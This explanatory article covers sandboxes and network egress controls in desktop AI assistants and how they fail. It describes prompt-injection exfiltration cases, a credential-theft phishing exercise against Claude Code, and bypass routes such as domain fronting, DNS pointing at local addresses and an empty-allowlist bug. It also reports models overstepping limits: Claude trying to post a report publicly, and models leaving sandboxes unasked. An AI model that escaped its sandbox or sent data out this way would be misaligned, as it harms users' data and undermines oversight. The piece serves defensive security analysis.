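# Sandbox escapes in desktop AI assistants and their effect on data exfiltration controls

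## Desktop AI assistants, sandboxes and the ways data can leave

A desktop AI assistant is an application on a user's computer in which a language model reads files, runs commands and uses other programs to carry out tasks. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. To limit the damage an assistant can do, vendors offer to run its commands in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, programs and network destinations they can reach. One purpose of the sandbox is to prevent exfiltration, the sending of data to someone who is not authorised to have it. Security researchers have found ways out of these sandboxes, and have also shown that files can leave through sandboxes that are working as designed.

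### One ordinary task

Suppose a user keeps a month of receipts in a folder and wants an expense report, one of the example tasks in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. The user connects the folder, which makes it the workspace, meaning the folder or folders the user has allowed the assistant to use. The typed request goes to the agent loop, the part of the assistant that sends context to the model, receives the model's requests for actions and has those actions carried out. The model runs on the vendor's servers, so the work takes many small exchanges between the model and the loop. The model sends a request for a list of the files, then for the contents of each receipt, and the loop returns them. The model then writes a short program to add up the amounts and lay out a spreadsheet, and the assistant runs it.

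Where that program runs depends on the product. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a local form of Cowork in which the agent loop runs directly on the user's computer, while the model's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user's operating system is the host, and the one inside the virtual machine is the guest. The loop that read the receipts therefore runs on the host, and the program that totals them runs in the guest. Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, and on the Pro and Max plans, only tasks that began on the user's computer before 6 October 2026 still run there. A cloud session fetches the receipts through the desktop application, which must be online, and can reach only connected folders. Claude Code and Codex still run commands on the user's own machine, though both also have cloud versions.

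All of these arrangements send data out over the network. Claude Code sends all user prompts and model outputs to the model's provider, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, and by default it also sends performance metrics to Anthropic and error logs to Sentry, a separate error-logging service. The user can switch both off. The text of the receipts must also be sent, because the model can work only on what it receives. The user has agreed to all this, so it isn't exfiltration. But the simplest protection, cutting the connection, is ruled out because at least the agent loop needs a route out.

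### The lethal trifecta

Now suppose that one receipt came from a stranger and contains a sentence, invisible on the page, telling the assistant to send the other files to an address on the internet. This attack is called prompt injection. The model reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if they came from the user. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, traced the problem in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) to the same trait that makes language models useful. They follow instructions in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are reading.

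Prompt injection seems unlikely to be eliminated. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts it with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by passing the input in a form that the database engine will never treat as a command. Language models have no comparable safeguard, because they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and the user's request and an attacker's instructions are both part of that text. The article advises treating prompt injection as a risk that will remain, and putting fixed limits, which do not depend on a model's judgement, on what the system can do when it happens.

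The harm from a successful injection depends on what else the assistant can do. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. With all three, an attacker can use the untrusted content to direct the assistant to collect private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this attack. A single tool can provide all three. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public comments from anyone, open the user's private projects and publish changes where others could see them.

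Willison tells users to avoid the combination altogether, which is difficult. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock*, a paper on a Linux sandbox, that a legitimate step often needs all three capabilities at once, so a single sandbox around the whole process cannot separate them. They propose splitting a task into stages so that no stage has both network access and exposure to untrusted content. This is awkward for the expense report, because the receipts are both the private data and the untrusted content. The remaining option is to restrict the outbound channel. Willison listed more than a dozen products with flaws of this kind and noted that vendors usually fixed them by closing the route out.

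### The two jobs of a sandbox

An egress control is a rule that limits outbound network traffic, together with the component that enforces it. The rule often takes the form of an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else refused. (Assistants use allowlists for commands as well.)

A sandbox has to protect the host as well as control egress. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for Apple computers, calls the boundary between the sandbox and the host "south" and the boundary between the sandbox and every other machine "north". The south boundary protects the host from the code inside, which might otherwise install malware or delete files outside the workspace. The north boundary keeps the data inside from leaving and stops a hostile agent from using the sandbox to attack others. In the expense report example, the totalling program might read the user's saved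 passwords if the south boundary failed, or send the receipts away if the north boundary failed.

A virtual machine with an open internet connection can protect the host computer, but it doesn't stop data from leaving. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which announces the sandbox for Claude Code, explains that the two protections also depend on each other. Without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files, such as the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines. Without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

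Codex's default mode for local work, described in OpenAI's *Sandbox*, lets it edit files and run routine commands within the workspace. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that network access is off unless someone turns it on. OpenAI's staff use a looser network policy, described in *Running Codex safely*, that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

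Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that Cowork's network access settings do not apply to the tools for fetching web pages and searching the web, or to outside tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The assistant may therefore still read strangers' web pages after a user has set network access to "none".

Many people use coding agents without a sandbox. Of the 68 coding-agent users who answered Prasakis's informal survey, 26 were using a sandbox and 35 had never used one. The sample was mostly engineers, a third of them in security. Actual sandbox use may be somewhat higher, since Codex applies its sandbox automatically and some respondents may not have counted it.

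### Escape, bypass and permitted leak

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists several ways a sandbox can stop giving complete protection: the code inside escapes to an unrestricted shell, reaches an unsandboxed helper program, or communicates through an unfiltered channel. For data theft, it helps to sort failures by where the code is running and whether the policy allows the data's destination.

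In a sandbox escape, code or influence confined to a sandbox gains the ability to act outside it. For example, a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) in the connected folder can lead outside that folder if the assistant checks where the link is but not where it points. When the agent loop runs on the host, influence can escape without any code breaking through the virtual machine, because text from inside the sandbox may cause the loop to do something on the host.

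In an egress bypass, data reaches a destination the policy forbids while the code that sent it stays inside the sandbox. For example, a filter might parse an address incorrectly and allow a connection to a server that is not on the allowlist.

Data can leak through a permitted channel without breaching the sandbox or its network allowlist. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated this in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. Hidden text in a document led Cowork to upload a confidential file to an attacker's Anthropic account through an Anthropic service that the allowlist permitted. Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering article, that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." In a post of the same title, Willison (2026) welcomed the article because vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly.

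These differences determine what a repair can achieve. Strengthening the virtual machine would not have protected PromptArmor's victim, because the only thing that left it was a request the rules allowed. An escape sends no data by itself, but code that has left the sandbox may also be able to bypass the egress filter. When a vendor treats a failure as a flaw in its product, it may publish a security advisory, a notice of which versions have the flaw, what it allows and how to fix it. The flaw may also receive a CVE, a public identifier for a specific software vulnerability.

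### Where the danger starts

Anthropic's article names three sources of risk. The first is the user, who may intend harm or may run a destructive command without understanding it. The second is the model, which may take a harmful action that nobody requested. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case inside the company in which an upload of a report to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. Had the attempt succeeded, the report would have been as exposed as if an attacker had leaked it. Models have also left sandboxes without being asked to, in order to complete a task. The third source is the outside attacker, who may use prompt injection or attack the software around the model by conventional means.

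A limit on the environment can prevent a leak without identifying whether a user, a model or an intruder is behind it. Anthropic argues that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leave it in any of these cases. Approval prompts and model training, by contrast, depend on a person or a model recognising a bad action.

### Why asking the user is not enough

Claude Code originally relied on the user's judgement. It could read files freely but needed approval to write files, run most commands or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the requests increased. By August 2026 the company put the approval rate at 97%.

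Most permission requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. An experiment commissioned by Anthropic is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a purpose-built environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, but the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. People might refuse more often when their own files are at risk, but the decline is what one would expect if repeated prompts make people less attentive.

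Some users stop reviewing what an agent asks to do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports approval was automatic, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it approves whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reaches a similar view, citing older research on permission requests and security warnings which suggests that a prompt does not ensure that people understand the request or weigh its consequences.

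A sandbox makes most permission prompts unnecessary. In its internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic saw 84% fewer prompts once commands ran inside fixed limits. OpenAI also combines sandboxing with approvals in Codex, where the sandbox sets the boundary and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask before crossing it.

### Why training the model is not enough

Developers also train models to ignore injected instructions, and the results have improved quickly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper led by the security firm Gray Swan AI with co-authors at Meta, reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 5 has since done better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based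 prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that on a broader test by Gray Swan attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. These rates are low, but an attacker who can plant the same text in thousands of documents needs only one success.

Claude Code's auto mode adds a second check by having a classifier, a separate model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, review commands in the user's place. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

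Consent was also the weak point in an exercise that Anthropic ran on itself in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee an email that read like a colleague asking a small favour and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine task instructions, but one of its set-up steps told Claude to read the employee's cloud-service credentials and send them to an outside server. The employee ran it. In 25 retries of the same prompt, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times. This figure measures how reliably one well-made prompt worked, not how often phishing succeeds in general.

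Anthropic attributes the result to the instruction having come from the user. The model's defences judge actions against the user's intent, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. The company adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. Training a model to distrust hidden text in documents does not address this case, because the text was in the user's own request. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the result, through an egress control that blocks the upload whatever its purpose and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach.

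"Only" may be slightly too strong. Auto mode now lists exfiltration among the actions its classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, and this rule might have caught the February prompt. But the classifier still has to recognise exfiltration to block it, whereas a network rule that refuses every unlisted server does not. The strengthened classifier still missed 7% of synthetic attacks in a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

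The component that applies a restriction, called its enforcement point, has to be somewhere an attacker cannot alter or bypass it. In Claude Code, as Anthropic described it in May 2026, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user clicking "approve" can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox.

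## How desktop assistants isolate the code they run

A desktop assistant can confine a command in two main ways. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor run the command as an ordinary program on the host and rely on the operating system to block certain actions. The local form of Claude Cowork runs it in a virtual machine. Programs open files, start other programs and use the network by making requests, called system calls, to the kernel, the core of an operating system. A sandboxed program on the host makes these calls to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let it escape. A program in a virtual machine makes them to the virtual machine's own kernel. To reach the host, it would also have to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, or misuse a connection between the virtual machine and the host.

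### Sandboxes that use the host's kernel

On a Mac, desktop assistants usually isolate commands with Seatbelt, which is part of macOS. The assistant writes a profile, a set of rules on files, network connections and other actions, and runs the command under it. The rules also apply to everything the command starts. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, though Chrome still uses it. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* why Cursor chose it anyway. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines were too slow to start and used too much memory.

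The Linux kernel has several features that developers can combine into a sandbox. Namespaces give a program its own view of the file system, the running processes or the network, and the bubblewrap tool sets them up without administrator rights. Seccomp filters block chosen system calls, and Landlock restricts access to particular files and folders. Codex combines bubblewrap with seccomp and keeps Landlock as a fallback, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp directly because no existing tool supported its list of files that the agent must not open. Seccomp alone could not enforce that list because its filters cannot easily get the path of the file a program wants to open.

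Claude Code's seccomp filter is optional. It blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. Without the filter, a sandboxed command may be able to get an unsandboxed program to act on its behalf.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to run a project's tests with its sandbox switched on. The model sends a request for a shell command. Claude Code, which runs on the host with all the developer's permissions, checks the text of the command against its permission rules. In the mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically, the developer usually sees no prompt. Claude Code then starts the command through Seatbelt or bubblewrap. The tests may start a compiler, which may start other programs, and the operating system applies the same limits to all of them. When the tests finish, Claude Code sends their output to the model.

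The text check is the weaker of the two because a command with a harmless name can run a script containing any code. The sandbox restricts the running process, so its limits still apply if an approved command does more than its name suggests, as Anthropic notes.

The command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folder the developer has added. It can read almost everything on the computer, including files that hold login credentials, unless the developer has blocked access to them. Codex and Cursor also start with broad read access. Developer tools load libraries and settings from all over a disk, so narrow read access by default would probably break many of them. But broad access lets code inside the sandbox read most secrets as easily as code outside it, and only the network restriction stops the sandboxed code from sending them elsewhere.

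Cursor and Claude Code now offer settings that restrict file reads further, but neither setting is on by default. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, Cursor 3.23, released on 1 October 2026, added a mode in which sandboxed commands on macOS and Linux can read only the workspace, the paths the user has listed and the system files that common tools need. Claude Code has an option that blocks reads of the home directory and other places where users keep files.

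Some files inside the project folder stay read-only. Claude Code protects its own settings, the command shell's start-up files, and Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. A command that could edit these files could give itself more permissions or leave behind a program for the host to run later without a sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a shorter list for Codex, covering Git's data and two folders of agent settings. The list in Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* also includes Claude Code's settings files, presumably because many developers use both products in the same project.

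The sandbox also limits what the command can contact. On Linux, its network namespace has no connection to the outside, and on a Mac, Seatbelt blocks outgoing connections. On both systems, the command can connect only to a proxy that Claude Code runs on the host to check each destination. On a Mac, the sandbox also blocks Apple Events, the messages with which one application controls another. A user can allow them, but Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command could then launch other applications outside the sandbox.

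Anthropic's permission prompts fell 84% after it introduced this sandbox. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies counted different things, so the figures can't show which sandbox interrupts people less, and neither measures security.

### Windows

Windows has no ready equivalent of Seatbelt. Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed on native Windows, so users who want the sandbox have to run Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows. Cursor also runs its Linux sandbox in WSL2. OpenAI built a native Windows sandbox for Codex, and Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes the failed attempts in unusual detail. When he joined the team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex run everything without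 restriction.

Wiesen's team considered three existing Windows mechanisms, including AppContainer and Windows Sandbox. AppContainer provides strong isolation, but it suits applications whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent may use almost any tool. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine that would have cut Codex off from the developer's actual project and tools, and the Home edition of Windows does not include it.

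The other candidate was integrity levels, a ranking in which Windows stops a lower-ranked process from writing to a higher-ranked file. Codex could have run at the low level with write access only to a workspace marked low. But every other low-level process on the computer could then have written to the workspace too, which Wiesen judged too risky. Gemini CLI's Windows sandbox does mark files as low, and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* notes that the mark stays on them after the session ends.

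OpenAI's first Windows sandbox prototype controlled file writes well. It created an artificial identity for the sandbox and ran each command under a token, the Windows object that records a process's identity and rights. Under this token, a command could write to a file only if both the user and at least one identity on a short list had permission. The list included the artificial identity, which had write access only to the workspace and other chosen folders.

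The prototype's network protection was poor. OpenAI wanted to avoid asking for the administrator rights that a suitable firewall rule needed, so the prototype pointed common tools at a dead address and put dummy versions of some programs in front of the real ones. This stopped ordinary tools from connecting, but a program could ignore these settings and open its own connection. Wiesen concedes that the design could not have withstood hostile code.

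The current version asks for administrator rights once, during set-up. It creates two extra Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks one of them from the network. When the model issues a command, Codex, running as the real user, starts a small helper program under one of these accounts. The helper creates a restricted token and starts the command with it. OpenAI needed the helper because Windows did not reliably let Codex launch a command directly with another account's restricted token. The new accounts initially could not read the developer's files, so the set-up program grants them read access to the developer's profile and the main program folders. Much like the default on a Mac, commands can read widely but write only in limited places, and they have no network access. The older design remains as a fallback with weaker network isolation.

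### A virtual machine for people who do not read code

Anthropic gave Cowork a stronger boundary mainly because most of its users are not programmers. A developer who is paying attention can often judge whether a shell command is safe, but an office worker often can't. Anthropic concluded that the boundary should be absolute and always on when users lack the expertise to approve exceptions. Cursor's objection to virtual machines also matters less for Cowork, because someone totalling receipts has little need for the Mac version of a compiler and can probably wait a little longer for the first result.

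Cowork's virtual machine uses Apple's Virtualization framework on Macs and Hyper-V on Windows. It has its own Linux kernel, file system and process list. Host files are absent from it unless the assistant mounts the folder that holds them, making that folder available inside the virtual machine. In Claude Code's sandbox, by contrast, code can read the rest of the disk unless a rule forbids it.

In the expense-report example, the agent loop on the host receives the model's request to run the totalling program and passes the program into the virtual machine. There, the program runs under restrictions that keep each session's user separate. It can open the receipts, because the user connected that folder, and it can use the virtual machine's own system files. It can't open the user's saved passwords, which stay in the host's keychain. Other rules inside the virtual machine restrict the program's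 system calls, and a filter limits the network destinations it can reach. The loop then returns the program's output to the model.

Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in this virtual machine. Two operate outside the guest's kernel and would keep working even if the agent gained full administrative control of the guest. The guest enforces the other four itself, so an intruder with full control of it could presumably switch them off. Anthropic kept these four minimal because the outer layers provide most of the protection.

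None of this stops a compromised agent from corrupting or deleting the receipts in the connected folder. Cowork therefore offers three ways to mount a folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. Companies can also restrict which folders their staff may connect. A drawback of the virtual machine is that the host's security software can't inspect it.

### How Cowork's agent left the virtual machine

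The first version of Cowork ran both the agent loop and the code inside a virtual machine. Claude worked there as an ordinary Linux user, with no sign that it was in a sandbox. Unlike Claude Code, Cowork had no process on the host that could exempt a command from the sandbox, so an attacker could not manipulate such a process into granting an exemption.

In this arrangement, the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude could not help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. Now, if the virtual machine fails, the file and web tools keep working, and only attempts to run commands or code return an error that the workspace is unavailable.

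Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the small programs that connect the assistant to other tools on the computer, out of the virtual machine. They had been harder to audit inside it and sometimes broke when it updated. Some had to communicate with a database or another program on the host, which they could not do from inside. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install, and administrators can disable them.

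Anthropic says that moving the loop to the host weakens security only minimally, because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That seems right for the code, but the loop also reads and writes files in connected folders, fetches web pages and runs the MCP servers that come with plugins. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, all of this happens on the host, where a permission system in the application is supposed to keep these actions within the rules. File access is therefore now controlled by a check in Anthropic's own software instead of by the hypervisor. This is a reason for concern, because the company's article on containment reports that established components such as hypervisors have proved dependable, while failures have occurred in the parts Anthropic wrote itself.

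Anthropic's guidance is also inconsistent on web access. According to the architecture overview, the application enforces the organisation's network settings on the loop, including web fetches. This conflicts with the warning in the company's safety guide. Until Anthropic reconciles the two, administrators should assume that the network settings do not restrict the web tools.

In July 2026 Anthropic made cloud sessions the default. An escape from a cloud sandbox would threaten Anthropic's systems, and perhaps other customers, before the user's laptop. Anthropic says its chat service, claude.ai, similarly runs code in containers on the company's servers, using a sandbox to protect those servers and keep customers apart.

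The move protects the receipts less. Once the desktop application supplies them, they are in an environment that may have its own network access, which raises the same questions about where it can send data.

### The products compared

Gemini CLI offers the widest choice of isolation mechanisms. Besides Seatbelt and a Windows sandbox, it can use a container, which has its own files but shares the host's kernel. On Linux, a user can add gVisor, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's system calls. gVisor is a compromise between a container and a virtual machine, and Google rates it the strongest isolation available in Gemini CLI.

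The evidence on Antigravity is thinner and comes mostly from outside Google. The blogger DeepakNess quoted Google's documentation for an early release, in which the sandbox was off by default, worked only on macOS and used Seatbelt. AgentUpdate Journal, a third-party guide, also lists nsjail (a Google tool that also relies on namespaces) for Linux and AppContainer for Windows. Vayghan reports in *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents* that the sandbox, when on, blocks network access unless the user allows it. Linux support has evidently arrived, since a Linux user complained in a thread on Google's forum, *Since antigravity IDE 2.0, Agent can't use terminal "connection reset by peer"*, that the sandbox stopped the agent from running any commands. It is unclear whether the sandbox is now on by default.

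| Product | Mechanism | Default state | Default network access for sandboxed commands | What runs outside | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap on Linux and WSL2; none on native Windows | Off | No domains at first; new ones need approval | File and web tools, local MCP servers, hooks, computer use | Anthropic |
| Codex | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux and WSL2; restricted accounts and firewall rules on Windows | On | Off | Connectors, MCP servers, browser and computer use, commands approved to leave | OpenAI |
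| Cursor | Seatbelt on macOS; Landlock and seccomp on Linux; the Linux sandbox in WSL2 on Windows | On for shell commands in the recommended mode | A built-in list of package and developer sites | MCP tools, web fetches, browser tools, commands that need wider access | Cursor |
| Gemini CLI | Seatbelt on macOS; containers, with gVisor as an option on Linux; integrity levels on Windows | Off for the whole-program sandbox | Open under the default Mac profile | Little if the whole program is inside; the interface and settings loader if only tools are | Google |
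| Antigravity | Seatbelt on macOS; reportedly nsjail on Linux and AppContainer on Windows | Off in an early release; now unclear | Off | The agent's own file access, by one user's account | DeepakNess, AgentUpdate Journal, Vayghan |

A sandbox's default settings matter at least as much as its mechanism. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all use Seatbelt on a Mac, but they give very different protection against data theft. Once switched on, Gemini CLI's Mac sandbox restricts writing by default but allows broad reading and open network access. This may prevent damage to files elsewhere on the disk, but it does almost nothing to stop exfiltration. Codex starts with the network off. Cursor is in between, because its default list of allowed sites includes GitHub and Google's cloud services, which accept uploads as well as supplying software.

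The assistants also differ in what they do when the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing. By default, Claude Code runs the commands without a sandbox, though a user or administrator can make it exit instead. According to Cursor, its assistant asks for approval if the Linux kernel is too old. Codex refuses to run a command on a Mac if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy. Claude Code's default is the most convenient of the three, but the worst for anyone relying on the sandbox as a security control.

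### What runs outside the sandbox

Most of these sandboxes wrap the commands an assistant runs. The assistant does much of its work in other ways, and the sandbox's rules may not apply to that work.

It is easy to overlook that a sandbox may not cover an assistant's built-in file tools. Claude Code usually reads documents with a built-in tool rather than a shell command. That tool runs inside Claude Code and follows separate permission rules, so a sandbox rule that denies commands access to a file does not stop the tool from opening it. Similarly, the list of allowed domains does not restrict the tool that fetches web pages. Antigravity seems to have a similar gap. A Mac user complained on Google's forum, in *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, that the sandbox blocked files that the agent could open directly. OpenAI's Codex, by contrast,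 includes its built-in file operations in the sandbox.

In Cowork, keeping file tools separate means they still work when the virtual machine does not. An application that handles a file request itself can also show the user exactly what it would open. Cursor, for example, shows a card with the full path and the reason for the request. This is harder with a shell command, because its text may not show which files it will touch.

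Claude Code runs local MCP servers outside the sandbox for much the same reasons as Cowork does. Many of them exist to reach something on the host, such as a database, and would be useless in a sandbox that blocked this. They run with the user's full access, as do command hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session. Anthropic probably leaves hooks unrestricted because they are meant to automate part of the user's own work and may need any tool the user has. This is reasonable as long as only the user decides what a hook contains.

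With computer use, the assistant operates applications on the screen by clicking and typing. An isolated desktop would lack the user's open documents and logged-in accounts, which the assistant usually needs. Claude therefore works on the real desktop, and the user grants permission for each application. Browser control has the same problem. Codex has controls for computer use and browser control that are separate from its command sandbox, and Cursor has a setting that stops the agent from running browser tools without approval.

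Some ordinary commands can't work inside a sandbox. Docker, which developers use to run containers, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and database clients often fail because they connect directly instead of through the proxy. Users can list such tools as exceptions, which lets them run with no restrictions on file or network access. Anthropic warns that a broad exception is risky when the tool takes its instructions from a file in the workspace, because Claude can edit that file.

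If a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. In the ordinary manual mode, the user must approve the retry, and in auto mode, a classifier decides. An existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry, which users may not expect if they wrote the rule with the sandbox in mind. Users who have turned off permission checks get no prompt. A strict mode prevents these retries.

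Cursor offers a similar retry, reviewed by a classifier on its own servers. Its developers found that agents tended to repeat blocked commands unchanged, so they rewrote the error messages to name the restriction and, in some cases, recommend asking for wider permissions. Agents then performed significantly better on Cursor's internal tests. But the change also alerts a blocked agent to the option of asking for wider permissions. An agent in Cowork's original design had no such option and would have had to find another method or give up.

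A user can close most of these gaps by putting the whole assistant inside a boundary. For Claude Code, Anthropic lists several ways to do this, including a container, a virtual machine and a separate program that applies the Seatbelt or bubblewrap sandbox to the entire process. File tools, hooks and local MCP servers are then subject to the same limits as commands. Anthropic recommends this for unattended work because it considers the command sandbox insufficient there. Gemini CLI offers a similar choice. Google argues for sandboxing only the tools because the interface and settings work better with the rest of the computer when they stay outside.

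Running the whole assistant inside a sandbox takes more effort and still leaves gaps. Anthropic's whole-process sandbox on Linux lists the files to protect only at launch, so the list does not cover a project that the agent downloads later in the session. The user must also give the assistant write access to its own settings folder, and changes to parts of that folder could affect the next session unless the user protects them separately. Because the agent loop also runs inside the sandbox, the sandbox must allow its traffic to the model provider.

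## How outbound traffic is filtered and where filters have failed

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program on the host that makes connections for other programs. The proxy checks the name of each requested server against an allowlist, looks up the server's numeric address and opens the connection. Codex has a similar proxy for use when someone turns on its network access, and Docker runs one on the host for each of its AI agent sandboxes. Each step in this design depends on an assumption that the proxy can't fully check.

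### The path of one request

When a project's tests need a library that isn't on the developer's computer, a package installer may try to download it from a public registry. The operating system blocks the installer from connecting directly, so Claude Code gives every command the proxy's location in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. The installer reads them and connects to the proxy. A program that ignores them gets an error, even if its server is on the allowlist. OpenAI's first Windows prototype relied on such settings alone, whereas Claude Code uses them only to direct traffic and relies on the operating system to block it.

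The block on outbound traffic has to cover every kind of traffic. Claude Code's proxy carries only TCP, the protocol behind most web pages and downloads, and Anthropic says other kinds cannot leave the sandbox. The design also assumes that no other program on the computer will relay messages for a sandboxed command. A Mac user can allow sandboxed commands to connect to servers on the same machine, and Anthropic warns that a server that requires no password, such as a debugger, could then act outside the sandbox on a command's behalf.

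The installer next gives the proxy the registry's hostname (the name in a web address) and a port number, which identifies a service on that server. At this point, the proxy's only information about the destination comes from the program it is supposed to restrict.

The proxy then compares the hostname with its lists. Claude Code's allowlist starts empty, so the first request for the registry waits for a decision. The developer may see a prompt and can allow the host for the session or permanently. In auto mode, Claude names the hosts that a command needs, and the classifier reviews them with the command. If they are approved, only that command can reach them.

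An allowlist entry may cover more or less than its author expects, and the proxy applies it as written. In Claude Code, an entry without a port number opens every port on the host. In Codex, according to OpenAI, an ordinary wildcard covers a domain's subdomains but not the domain itself, while a double wildcard covers both. A rule that denies a host always overrides one that allows it.

The proxy then looks up the name's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The domain's owner controls where the name leads and could point an allowed name at a service on the developer's own computer, which the proxy can reach even when the sandboxed command can't. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address the lookup returned. It now refuses an allowed name that leads only to local addresses. These include the computer itself and the address where cloud servers fetch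 information about themselves, often including credentials.

OpenAI says that Codex also blocks, by default, domain names that point to private addresses, which homes and companies use internally. Claude Code lets an allowed domain name connect to these addresses. This is convenient for developers whose company runs its own package registry, but they have to trust the owner of every allowed domain not to point a name into the company's network.

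OpenAI describes Codex's lookup check as best-effort. A domain's owner can change the address a lookup returns between the check and the connection, so any such check is reliable only if the proxy connects to the address it examined. Claude Code skips its own check for traffic it forwards to a company's proxy, because that proxy does the lookup.

Finally, the proxy connects to the registry and relays data in both directions. Most sites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, and Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt it by default, so it can't detect whether the installer is fetching a library or sending a password. This is one reason files can leave through approved sites.

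The proxy also cannot confirm that the encrypted request is for the site the installer named. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same addresses, so a program can name an allowed site to the proxy and a different one inside the encrypted request, a technique called domain fronting. Docker says this limitation is inherent to proxying encrypted web traffic. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported another filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a cloud service. Vercel did not yet have a fix.

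Anthropic suggests that users who need stronger guarantees run their own proxy, which decrypts and inspects the traffic. Claude Code's allowlist, prompts and local-address check no longer apply to traffic sent through that proxy, so it has to do all the filtering. Claude Code has two proxies, one for web requests and one for SOCKS, a more general protocol for relaying connections. A sandboxed command can use either, so if a user replaces only one, hostile code can use whichever proxy has the weaker filter.

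### An empty allowlist that allowed everything

Claude Code's sandbox uses sandbox-runtime, an open-source Anthropic package. In versions before 0.0.16, an empty allowlist, which a user might set to block all network access, turned the network restrictions off instead. According to the advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a bug in the sandboxing logic could let sandboxed code make network requests outside the sandbox.

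The software started a proxy only if the allowlist had entries, which was correct because a proxy is unnecessary when no servers are permitted. But it used the same check to decide whether to restrict the network at all, so an empty list left the command with the computer's ordinary connection. Since the fix, any network policy, even an empty one, removes direct access, and the number of entries affects only whether the proxy starts.

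The flaw was in both the macOS and Linux sandboxes and affected Claude Code from the sandbox's release in October 2025 until late November. A list with even one domain on it worked as intended, so an empty list, the strictest policy a user could write, gave less protection than a looser one. The flaw was easy to miss in testing because a developer who allowed one site would have seen the sandbox correctly block another. Trying any connection with an empty list would have exposed it.

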